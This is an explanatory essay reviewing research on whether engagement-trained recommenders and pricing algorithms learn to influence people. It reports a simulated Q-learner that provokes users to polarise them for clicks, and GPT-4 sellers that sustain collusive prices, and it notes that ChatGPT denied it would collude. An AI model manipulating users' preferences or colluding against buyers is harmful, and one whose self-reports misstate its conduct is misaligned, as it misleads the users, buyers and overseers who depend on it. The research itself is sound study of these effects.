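Real operators can't observe preferences, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated records of what users saw and chose. Recommenders trained with this network in place of users scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it when tested on the simulated users themselves. The network was less reliable for measuring harm. It ranked the penalised and unpenalised policies correctly but underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one. It gave the original unpenalised long-horizon policy a sum of 8.91, when the true figure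 was 6.33, and a score by initial preferences of 1.28 instead of −0.08.

The penalty also discourages good changes, such as learning to enjoy difficult music, unless they would have happened anyway. And it can still reward harmful influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but would never pursue it if left alone. An AI assistant judged by the preferences he would naturally have kept would be rewarded for pushing him into poetry, even though he will hate being a poet.

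### A causal test for user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, ask how to tell whether a recommender has learned to exploit its influence. They call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates users' opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement.

Their causal diagram contains the recommendations, the record of the user's clicks, the rewards and the user's hidden opinions. They use the example of two students, Alice and Bob, to explain why the diagram needs the hidden opinions. Both students click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the photos. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

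A recommendation can affect later rewards either through the click record, as designers intend, or through users' hidden opinions, which affect later clicks. The path through opinions creates an instrumental control incentive by Everitt and colleagues' criterion. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering learnable if changing opinions would also raise the expected reward.

They decide whether a particular recommender exploits tampering by imagining the same training in a world where recommendations cannot change the user's later preferences. If the resulting policy would make a different recommendation in at least one state, the original policy exploits tampering. This applies the test for credited influence to a whole learned policy.

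The test is too strict as written. Training involves chance, so two runs may differ in some rarely visited state for reasons unrelated to influence. A recommender that changes users' tastes by accident and then follows the new tastes would also count as exploiting tampering. The comparison is also possible only in simulation, since no operator has real users whose opinions are unaffected by what they read.

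Kasirzadeh and Evans also doubt Everitt and colleagues' remedy, which is to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the original user. If someone became interested in politics independently of the recommender, such a system would keep serving their old tastes. To avoid this, designers would have to separate natural changes from those the recommender caused. Kasirzadeh and Evans say an earlier version of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' work made progress on this problem, but they consider it unsolved.

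### A recommender that learns to polarise

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The five types of user start with these chances of clicking.

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
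| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Centrists' chances of clicking don't change. The rule simplifies a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

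Suppose the factor is always 1.1. A recommender that shows a strong left user only left-wing articles gets an average of 12 clicks. If it begins with seven right-wing articles, it gets an average of only 0.7 clicks from them, but the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article rises to 0.75. The remaining 23 recommendations then add an average of 17.25 clicks, for a total of 17.95. The two strategies have the same average number of clicks after 13 recommendations. If only the first eight recommendations count, showing this user right-wing articles never increases the average number of clicks.

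Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learner with a discount rate of 0.999, so it gave later clicks nearly full weight. It wasn't given the user's type. They then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type. With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter showing left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. The pattern was the same for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. Centrists got recommendations that matched their original preferences. The same phases appeared with four types of user that were not used in training, and repeated training runs produced much the same policy.

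A much simpler recommender got about as many clicks as the Q-learner. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then showed whichever had the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the Q-learner still settled on what looks like deliberate polarisation. But the simple recommender also polarised people by chance, since about a third of its random choices came from the opposing side. If each such article multiplied a strong partisan's chance of clicking by 1.1, three would raise it from 0.40 to 0.53. The simple recommender's total therefore doesn't show how many clicks a harmless one could get.

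Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report running their counterfactual test, but its result is easy to predict. If right-wing articles had no effect on a strong left user, then once the recommender had identified the user, showing each one would reduce expected clicks by 0.3 with no later gain, so the same training should not produce the second phase.

### Why the strategy is not a plan

The Q-learner stores only a table of values, even though identifying a person's politics, provoking them and then gaining clicks from the reaction looks like planning. Each entry in the table gives the expected future clicks from recommending a certain source to a user with a certain record, which is how many articles from each source the user has seen and clicked on. The record is a crude user model, but the table has no entry for opinions or for the effect of an article on them.

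After each recommendation, the algorithm moves the relevant value towards the sum of the result (1 for a click or 0 for none) and the highest value stored for the new record. When polarised users click more often late in an episode, the values of the late records rise. Over many episodes, these increases spread back one step at a time to earlier records. Eventually, for a user who seems left-wing, a right-wing article in the second quarter has a higher value than a left-wing one.

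A stored value does predict how people will respond, in that it forecasts a total number of clicks, but only by summarising what followed similar records in the past. If opposing articles suddenly stopped polarising people, the Q-learner would keep showing them until disappointing results had propagated back through its table of values. A planner with a rule for how articles change opinions could switch as soon as someone corrected the rule. By this standard, the Q-learner influences people by crediting earlier choices with later clicks, without planning that influence.

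The Q-learner has to polarise many users to learn that polarising them increases its reward. On a real platform, some of the harm would therefore occur before it had learned the strategy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans chose tabular Q-learning over deep Q-learning, the neural-network version common in industry, because the tabular version provably converges to the best policy. The proof assumes that the record contains everything relevant to what happens next, but here users with different hidden opinions can have the same record, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. The evidence that the strategy is a stable result comes from the repeated training, which they suggest extending to deep Q-learning.

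### Worlds built so that influence pays

Both simulations were designed so that the recommender could do better by changing users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which a reinforcement learner would act on this incentive, and that this will not be true of all real settings. They add that their method learns how preferences change from ordinary interaction data, so an operator could in principle apply it to real users. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that they wanted to test whether a learner would exploit a known type of influence, not to model polarisation in detail. They concede that their simulation is less informative about how tampering would appear in practice.

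The replies adequately answer the objection as it applies to whether harmful influence requires a representation of that influence. An experiment testing whether a learner without such a representation can find a profitable strategy has to make one available. Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner found one that took several steps, involved an early sacrifice and differed from user to user. The objection is much stronger against any conclusion about the amount of harm. If opposing articles made partisans more moderate, the same algorithm would have no incentive to show them. Evidence from real platforms is needed to determine how real users respond.

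The simulated users are also unusually passive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' users must pick something from every mix, and Kasirzadeh and Evans's users stay for all 30 recommendations however annoying they find them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who limit their own exposure. A user who gradually cuts back returns to their original opinion, but only by eventually leaving the platform. A more flexible user can keep their opinion drift within a chosen limit and still get some benefit. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the model to social networks and finds conditions in which users prefer to adapt this way, even though they consume less.

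It is also unclear how much these simulated shifts would matter to a person. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use "preference" for whatever drives a choice at a given moment, and Kasirzadeh and Evans represent it as a probability of clicking. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) distinguish short-term wants from practical goals, identity and lasting values, all of which can change. They argue that AI alignment should govern how systems affect all of these over time. A user who clicks on more left-wing articles may have changed a habit without changing any political value.

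### Training inside a model of the user

Later work has rewarded influence directly. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), Sparr rewarded simulated recommenders for manipulating political beliefs, including one meant to polarise users and one meant to depolarise them. He doesn't claim that this is happening on real platforms, or even that current systems could do it. In *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024), the reward measures how close simulated users' opinions are to a chosen target. The designers intended the influence in both cases, so these experiments don't show whether a reward for clicks would produce it.

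A more relevant development is the use of learned simulators to train recommenders for engagement. RecoMind builds its simulator from a company's existing click predictors. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a model that predicts a user's response from their history. The paper tests whether the model reacts to changes in preference by altering the history, for example by turning five-star ratings into one-star ratings, and finds that the predicted engagement changes accordingly. It also compares recommenders by their total reward over ten turns of interaction with the simulated user.

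Such a simulator can represent how earlier recommendations affect later responses. If the simulator's training data contain a pattern like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans built in, a recommender could learn to polarise users without first trying it on real people. The finished recommender might be a table or network with no model of how recommendations affect users, but the system that produced it would have used one. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' penalty needs the same kind of model, because an operator can't penalise a change in users without predicting it.

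## Social media feeds and the claim that they reshape their users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on keeping advanced AI under human control, Stuart Russell argues that a feed maximises clicks by changing "the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than by showing people what they like. It can then offer items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. According to Computing's *Social media*, Russell claimed in his later BBC Reith Lectures that these algorithms have changed what people take in more successfully than any dictator has.

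Russell compares the algorithm to "any rational entity" that learns to change its environment, which suggests a planner. But he also writes, in a sentence that Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us*, that such algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent". His claim is therefore best read as one about credited influence. It combines four smaller claims:

- Feeds change what people want.
- The change raises the score that the company trains the feed to raise.
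- Training favours the change for that reason, and doesn't merely produce it as a side effect.
- The effect is large enough to alter politics.

Each of these could be false even if the ones before it are true.

### Immediate clicks as a rival explanation

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff, posting as zdgroff, agreed that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubted that existing ones do. He argued that making a person more predictable is hard, so any gain would be lost in random noise, and that a feed can gain more by showing people what they are already likely to click on. In the comments, he added that changing someone probably takes many videos, and that the clicks on those videos should far outweigh any later gain from having changed the viewer.

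He also distinguished preferences from information. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may click on its next ten videos without having acquired a new preference. Ozzie Gooen, a commenter, thought there was little difference between the two and asked whether public disagreement about abortion would count as a matter of preferences or information.

Another commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation for extreme content in feeds. People click on it straight away, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them, and they become more extreme as a result. If so, training would probably select the same model even if extreme content had no effect on how predictable people are. The harm could be just as great, but training would not have rewarded the model for changing people.

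A new ranking can gain clicks by matching tastes that users already have or by changing those tastes. Suppose a company compares a new ranking with its current one, and let m be the gain in clicks from matching tastes and c the further gain from changing them. The company keeps the new ranking if m + c is positive. If m is 2% and c is 0.5%, the company would have kept the new ranking anyway, and the change in users is a side effect. If m is −0.2% and c is 0.5%, the company keeps it only because users changed. Freitas-Groff argues that c is small compared with m, and reallyeli argues that m is already positive for extreme content. Both may be right about most comparisons, but a company that makes many comparisons will find m close to zero in some of them, and there a small c can determine which ranking it keeps.

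Vendrov and Nixon also retreated from strong claims about harm. Their essay *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, which calls for more work on recommenders, listed political radicalization among the side effects of feeds tuned to clicks and time spent. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

### How companies train feeds

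Much of a feed algorithm's training is in predicting immediate engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. This stage of training does not reward the algorithm for any change it causes in users.

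Reinforcement learning can credit a system for the changes it causes in its users. In a reply to Freitas-Groff, the commenter Flodorner cited a paper on Facebook's experiments with using deep Q-learning to adjust its notifications. Flodorner reasoned that the system would have an incentive to change users' preferences if the information it received about users depended on those preferences. It is unclear from the paper whether a myopic method would have done as well. Researchers have also published a reinforcement-learning recommender that they tried on YouTube. Outsiders can't inspect the algorithms these companies currently run, so these publications don't show how common the method is.

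Companies choose between versions of a feed with A/B tests. They randomly assign users to two versions, compare a measure such as time spent, and keep the one that scores better. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's own tests found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed.

An A/B test is an outer loop, and the effects it measures depend on how long it runs. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. A two-week test therefore mainly measures how well a version matches users' existing tastes, like the loop in the headline example that compares totals before the fifth showing. A test that runs for several months can also reward a version for changing its users.

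Noise is less of an obstacle to such a loop than Freitas-Groff suggests. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), an experiment needs about 157,000 people in each group to detect a difference in engagement of one hundredth of a standard deviation. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020 (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). A company of that size can select for effects far too small for an academic experiment to find.

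People run this loop, unlike the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. If time on the site and angry arguments both rise after a change, the product team can work out why and decide whether to keep the change. If they keep it because they expect angrier users to stay longer, the company has planned the influence, but the plan is not in its ranking model, so inspecting the model would not reveal it. Developers who choose chatbot updates by user ratings are in a similar position.

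Engineers can foresee only some of the effects of a ranking algorithm. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* cites Facebook's successive ranking measures, which early on included clicks, likes, comments and total time spent, as an example of how little control engineers have over the outcome. Users adapt to whatever the algorithm rewards, and the company then adjusts the algorithm again.

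### Experiments on users' attitudes

Stray and colleagues tested whether a different feed ranking would change users. They recruited 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X, who installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds between September 2024 and February 2025, which included the US presidential election. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking. The others received one of five alternatives that used language-model classifiers to find constructive posts. One alternative replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable.

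The main outcome was affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party combined with warmth towards one's own. Across the five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 0-to-100 scale, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, which is about how much it grows in two and a half years on the long-term trend in the United States. The largest reductions came from adding news from credible sources (0.044 standard deviations) and from promoting constructive posts while demoting insults and outrage (0.042). Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

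The researchers designed these feeds to influence users, and the classifiers only rated posts. The result is good evidence that ranking can change attitudes, but it doesn't establish that the companies' own ranking had made people more hostile.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 of these users had the chronological feed and 3,759 had the algorithmic one, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The table gives these effects in standard deviations. If switching the algorithm off had undone the effect of switching it on, the two columns would have opposite signs.

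| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarization. Switching it off had no statistically significant effects, although that group was three times as large.

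Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Users who had the algorithm switched on were more likely to start following conservative activists, so turning it off would not bring back their old feed. Among the small number whose feeds the researchers recorded, a chronological feed would by then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

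This is plausible, but nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off. The evidence that people keep following such accounts comes from the other group, who were already using the algorithm and whose lists of followed accounts did not change when they lost it. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from people who don't, for example in how much control they want, and Gauthier and colleagues concede that they can't rule out this explanation.

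The direction of the shift also can't be attributed to click-maximisation alone. X's algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, while for liberal posts the difference was 3%. Gauthier and colleagues say their results depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, but they also cite a study that found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, under different ownership.

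*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites reports from late 2025 that X was switching to its language model, Grok, to rank posts, and had begun to rank the feed of followed accounts as well. A language model could model users in much more detail than a click predictor, and it might also represent how posts affect readers. The experiments described here all ended before those reports, so they did not measure the effects of such a feed.

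In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied how much hostile political content people saw on X. *Science* published a later version in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or disregard for democratic norms, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder.

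Experiments on a site resembling YouTube found much smaller effects. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report four studies on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants in all. In three studies, people chose up to five videos. After each one, the site offered either three videos that shared that video's slant and one that opposed it, or two of each. In the fourth study, people watched a sequence that either stayed at one level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Because sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from long exposure. They also don't rule out effects on small vulnerable groups, and they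 note that YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, perhaps after it had already done harm.

The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues lasted much longer. For three months around the 2020 US election, they reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% for a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,377 users. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues summarise a related study in which Andrew Guess and his co-authors gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. That study also found no effect on political attitudes, although people used the platforms less.

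These null results conflict less with the later experiments than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues found a drop in polarization less than a quarter that size, and the shifts in policy views on X were at most about that size. The Guess study also tested only switching the algorithm off, and doing that on X had no effect either.

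Together these experiments support the claim that feeds can change people's attitudes, though usually by a small amount and not in every setting.

### Whether divisive content raises the score

Milli and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter's engagement ranking selected with those users would otherwise have seen. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the user's algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets without knowing which feed each came from.

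The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Users valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but they valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (0.18). Twitter found in its own tests that the same kind of ranking increased time on the platform, so a feed can apparently raise engagement with political content that its users say they don't want.

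Piccardi and colleagues did not find that hostility raised engagement. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Moving hostile posts down the feed had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. Under Stray and colleagues' less divisive rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

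Even a clear link between hostile posts and engagement would not settle Russell's argument. He claims that users click more after they have been changed, but these results mostly concern how users respond to different content. Ranking angry posts higher can increase the time people spend on a feed because they already respond to such posts, even if making them angrier people would add nothing. Separating these two effects would require comparing how changed and unchanged users respond to the same posts. None of these experiments reports whether users became more predictable.

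### Mood, attitudes and lasting preferences

The audit by Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, which they say may not persist. The effects on mood that Piccardi and colleagues found may not persist either. In short surveys shown in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. A survey after the experiment, which asked how often people had felt these emotions while reading social media, found no significant difference.

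Attitudes to the other party changed for at least as long as the experiments lasted, but the researchers didn't follow people for long afterwards. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants the day after their study ended. Participants in the studies by Stray, Gauthier and Nyhan answered the final questions while their feeds were still altered. Stray and colleagues believe six months was long enough for users to adjust, and that the effect would continue for as long as the ranking did, which is different from lasting after a return to the old feed.

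An attitude is also not the same as a preference about what to read. The accounts that people followed on X are closer to what Russell has in mind, because following an account determines what someone sees later. But Freitas-Groff's distinction applies here too, since a conservative user who discovers a conservative activist through the algorithm and follows them may have learned that the account exists without acquiring a new taste. The finding that policy views also shifted makes it less likely that users only learned about new accounts.

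### From small effects to political ones

Field experiments alter the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. They therefore miss any effect that works through what other people post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of US politicians, who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Their posts reach people in both the treatment and control groups.

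For this reason Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than they measured. They also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Milli and colleagues note that their comparison with a chronological feed could also understate the algorithm's effects. If the algorithm has already led people to write angrier tweets or influenced whom they follow, the chronological feed contains some of those effects too.

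These are good reasons to think that the experiments could miss large effects, but they are not evidence that large effects exist. Researchers come closer to measuring the total effect when they pay people to leave Facebook altogether. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving reduced political polarization, and a 2020 experiment in which it reduced support for Trump, though the reduction did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance. But leaving Facebook also removes friends' posts, groups and news, so the ranking may account for only part of these results. None of these experiments provides evidence of consequences on the scale of the end of NATO.

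### Testing what training credits

Russell claims in part that training favours changes in users because they raise the score. This is the part most relevant to uninformed optimizers, and outside researchers have hardly been able to test it. They can change what a feed shows, but Kasirzadeh and Evans's counterfactual test works only in simulation.

In the comments on Freitas-Groff's post, Freitas-Groff and the commenter reallyeli each proposed an experiment. Freitas-Groff would let one group use a recommender and keep another group away from it, then put both in the same environment and see whether the first group had become more predictable. reallyeli objected that this would test whether the recommender changes people, but not why training had produced that behaviour. He suggested giving the algorithm a choice between an item that many people click on and one that fewer people click on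 but that polarises those who do. An algorithm that learned to pick the less popular item would be giving up clicks now for a more polarised audience. He didn't know whether suitable items exist.

A company could run a version of both with its ordinary A/B tests. After several months, it would put the two groups back on the same feed and measure how much more the users of the new version still engaged. That difference estimates c, the part of the gain that comes from changed users, although it would also include the effect of any accounts they had discovered and followed. Subtracting it from the total gain gives m. The company could count how often, across many past tests, the version it kept would have lost if users had not changed.

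## Pricing algorithms: similar harm from trial and error and from reasoning

Outsiders can't check what training rewards in a social media feed, but they can in a simulated market. Economists have also given the same pricing task to simple learners and to language models, so the two can be compared directly. In this task, a seller gains if its pricing leads rivals to keep their prices high, which harms buyers because they pay more. The buyers' tastes never change, so these experiments provide no evidence about preference shift.

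### The market

The two main studies use a market with two sellers of similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every period the sellers set their prices at the same time. Suppose 100 buyers then each choose one of the products or neither. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = 100 · exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

If each seller picks the most profitable price given the other's, both charge about $1.47, which is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises each seller's profit from about $22 to $34 per period. Customers pay 31% more, and the number who buy falls from 94 to 73.

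High prices are hard to maintain because each seller is tempted to undercut. If both charge $1.92 and one cuts its price to $1.66, its profit rises by 7 to about 41 and its rival's falls to 20. But if the rival retaliates and both earn the competitive profit in the next period, the seller that cut its price loses 12, which is more than it gained. A seller whose rival retaliates in this way does better to keep its price high.

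### Learning high prices by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learners set prices. Like Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, these learners store a table of values and have no explicit model of how others respond. Each learner could choose among 15 prices and observed only both learners' prices from the previous period, so its table held 3,375 values, one for each price in each of 225 possible situations.

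The learners chose prices at random at first and gradually relied more on their tables. Calvano and colleagues stopped a session once neither learner's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. This took about 400,000 periods with little random exploration, 850,000 in the middle of the range of settings they tried, and several million with a lot of exploration.

They measured the result by how far average profit π had risen from the competitive level πᴺ towards the monopoly level πᴹ:

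Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ).

Δ ranged from 70% to 90% across the settings and was 85% in the main experiment of 1,000 sessions. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one learner to cut its price for a single period. The other learner then cut its own price, and both usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging $1.78, the second learner dropped its price to about $1.54, and the first learner's discounted profits fell by 3 to 4% overall. When the first learner's cut was chosen to maximise immediate profit, it did not increase its discounted profits in more than 95% of cases.

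### Language models in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave the task to two copies of GPT-4. Each period, each copy received its production cost, a price ceiling, up to 100 periods of market history and its notes from the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The prompt asked each copy to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a computer. The two copies could communicate only through their prices.

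Fish and colleagues tested two prompts that differed by a few lines, running 21 markets of 300 periods with each. The first prompt repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Over the last 50 periods, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits were close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was $1.69 and the average profit was 28.6.

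The reminder about lower prices added no new information. When asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, fresh copies of the model with the first prompt answered yes all 20 times. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller the first prompt and its rival the second, the seller with the second prompt charged less and earned more. Avoiding undercutting, as the first prompt encourages, is therefore profitable mainly when both sellers do it.

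Of 88,419 sentences in the models' plans, 239 contained the term "price war" or a close variant, and by an automated measure of meaning, 221 of these were about avoiding one. About 60% of those came from models given the first prompt. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the markets to an early period and replaced a model's notes with a single sentence advising it to avoid a price war. Its next price was 3.9 cents higher on average than in the original run. When the replacement sentence recommended undercutting, the price was 3.8 cents lower. Both tests removed the rest of the notes, so their removal can't explain both changes.

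This is evidence of planned influence, because a written prediction about the rival's reaction changed what the seller did. But the effect is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and it covers only the next price, so it doesn't show how much of the overall price increase comes from such predictions.

The predictions may also have exaggerated the risk of retaliation. With the first prompt, a seller's next price was about 1 cent lower when its rival's price was 10 cents lower. With the second prompt, the difference was only 0.2 cents. These are averages over ordinary price movements, and a large cut might have provoked a stronger response. Still, a seller that overestimates retaliation has just as much reason to keep its price high.

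Asking a model about its planning doesn't necessarily reveal it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no.

### How many trials each needed

| Sellers | Periods | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 400,000 to several million | 70–90% |
| GPT-4, first prompt | 300 | Close to 100% |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 300 | 55% |

At five minutes per period, 850,000 periods would take about eight years and 300 would take 25 hours. The language models can reach high prices in fewer than 300 periods. In one log that Fish and colleagues reproduce, the sellers opened at $1.50 and $3.75, and both charged $1.80 by the ninth period.

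A Q-learner is slow because it updates only one value per period, so in 300 periods it could update at most 300 of its 3,375 values. With the settings of Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, it would still choose more than 99% of its prices at random at that point. GPT-4 could use what it had already learned about prices and competitors from its training text.

The ratio of nearly 3,000 to 1 overstates the advantage of prediction, however. Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule alone requires 100,000 periods without a change, and their learners' profits began to rise long before that. Fish and colleagues stopped after 300 periods, whether or not prices had settled. Trial and error can also be faster than Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues later cited work by Frick in which a different reinforcement-learning method learned to collude in much less time, also without supervision.

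A company could also train Q-learners in simulation, where a session takes seconds, but much of what they learn applies only to the rival they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired learners from different sessions, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. With retraining, Δ recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. In a real market, retraining could still take tens of thousands of periods, during which the company would earn less.

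### Whether the Q-learners really collude

High prices alone don't show that the learners influence each other. Economists generally reserve "collusion" for prices that sellers keep high because rivals would punish a cut. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls this genuine collusion, and uses "spurious" for cases where prices stay high because the learners have failed to discover that a cut would raise their profits.

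Spurious collusion does occur. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices among Q-learners that had no memory or cared only about the current period, so the threat of retaliation could not have sustained those prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a mathematical account in which Q-learners lock in high prices once they stop experimenting.

In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues attribute Asker's result to how the learners explored. The learners began with very high estimates of every price's value. Trying a price lowered its estimate, so the learner tried another, until the estimates matched actual profits. With random exploration, learners without memory almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, but patient learners with memory still earned more than 80% of monopoly profits.

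A newer objection concerns the retaliation itself. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market and reproduced the response to a price cut in nearly all of them. They then switched learning off and tested the finished strategies:

- In 960 pairs, a seller also cut its price when its rival raised its own to the monopoly level.
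- In 914 pairs, every possible starting combination of prices led back to the same price or cycle. Prices would therefore have recovered from any disturbance, whatever caused it.
- The one-period price cut that Calvano and colleagues had tested lost money in 92% of pairs. But the best possible strategy against the rival's fixed strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the learning algorithms never try the profitable deviation, not because retaliation would make deviating unprofitable.

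Calvano and colleagues had already addressed some of this in 2020. They reported that prices returned to the same level from every starting point in 92% of sessions, and argued that cooperation has to be this robust to survive random experiments. They also pointed out that after a small price cut, both learners cut prices further before raising them again, which they would not expect from a system that mechanically returns to rest. This argument is weak because a mechanical return could also pass through low prices, and their own map of one session shows prices doing this. They note that some textbook strategies also punish price rises, because they punish any departure from the agreed price, but they find it puzzling that the learners acquired this behavior by trial and error.

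In about half of the sessions in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, neither learner could have gained by deviating from the prices they had settled on. This was true of only one in 1,024 of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs. However, they trained those pairs differently, for a fixed two million steps with a restart from random prices every 10,000 steps. They repeated their tests on only five pairs trained by the original rules, so the average gain of 17.5% may not apply to the original learners.

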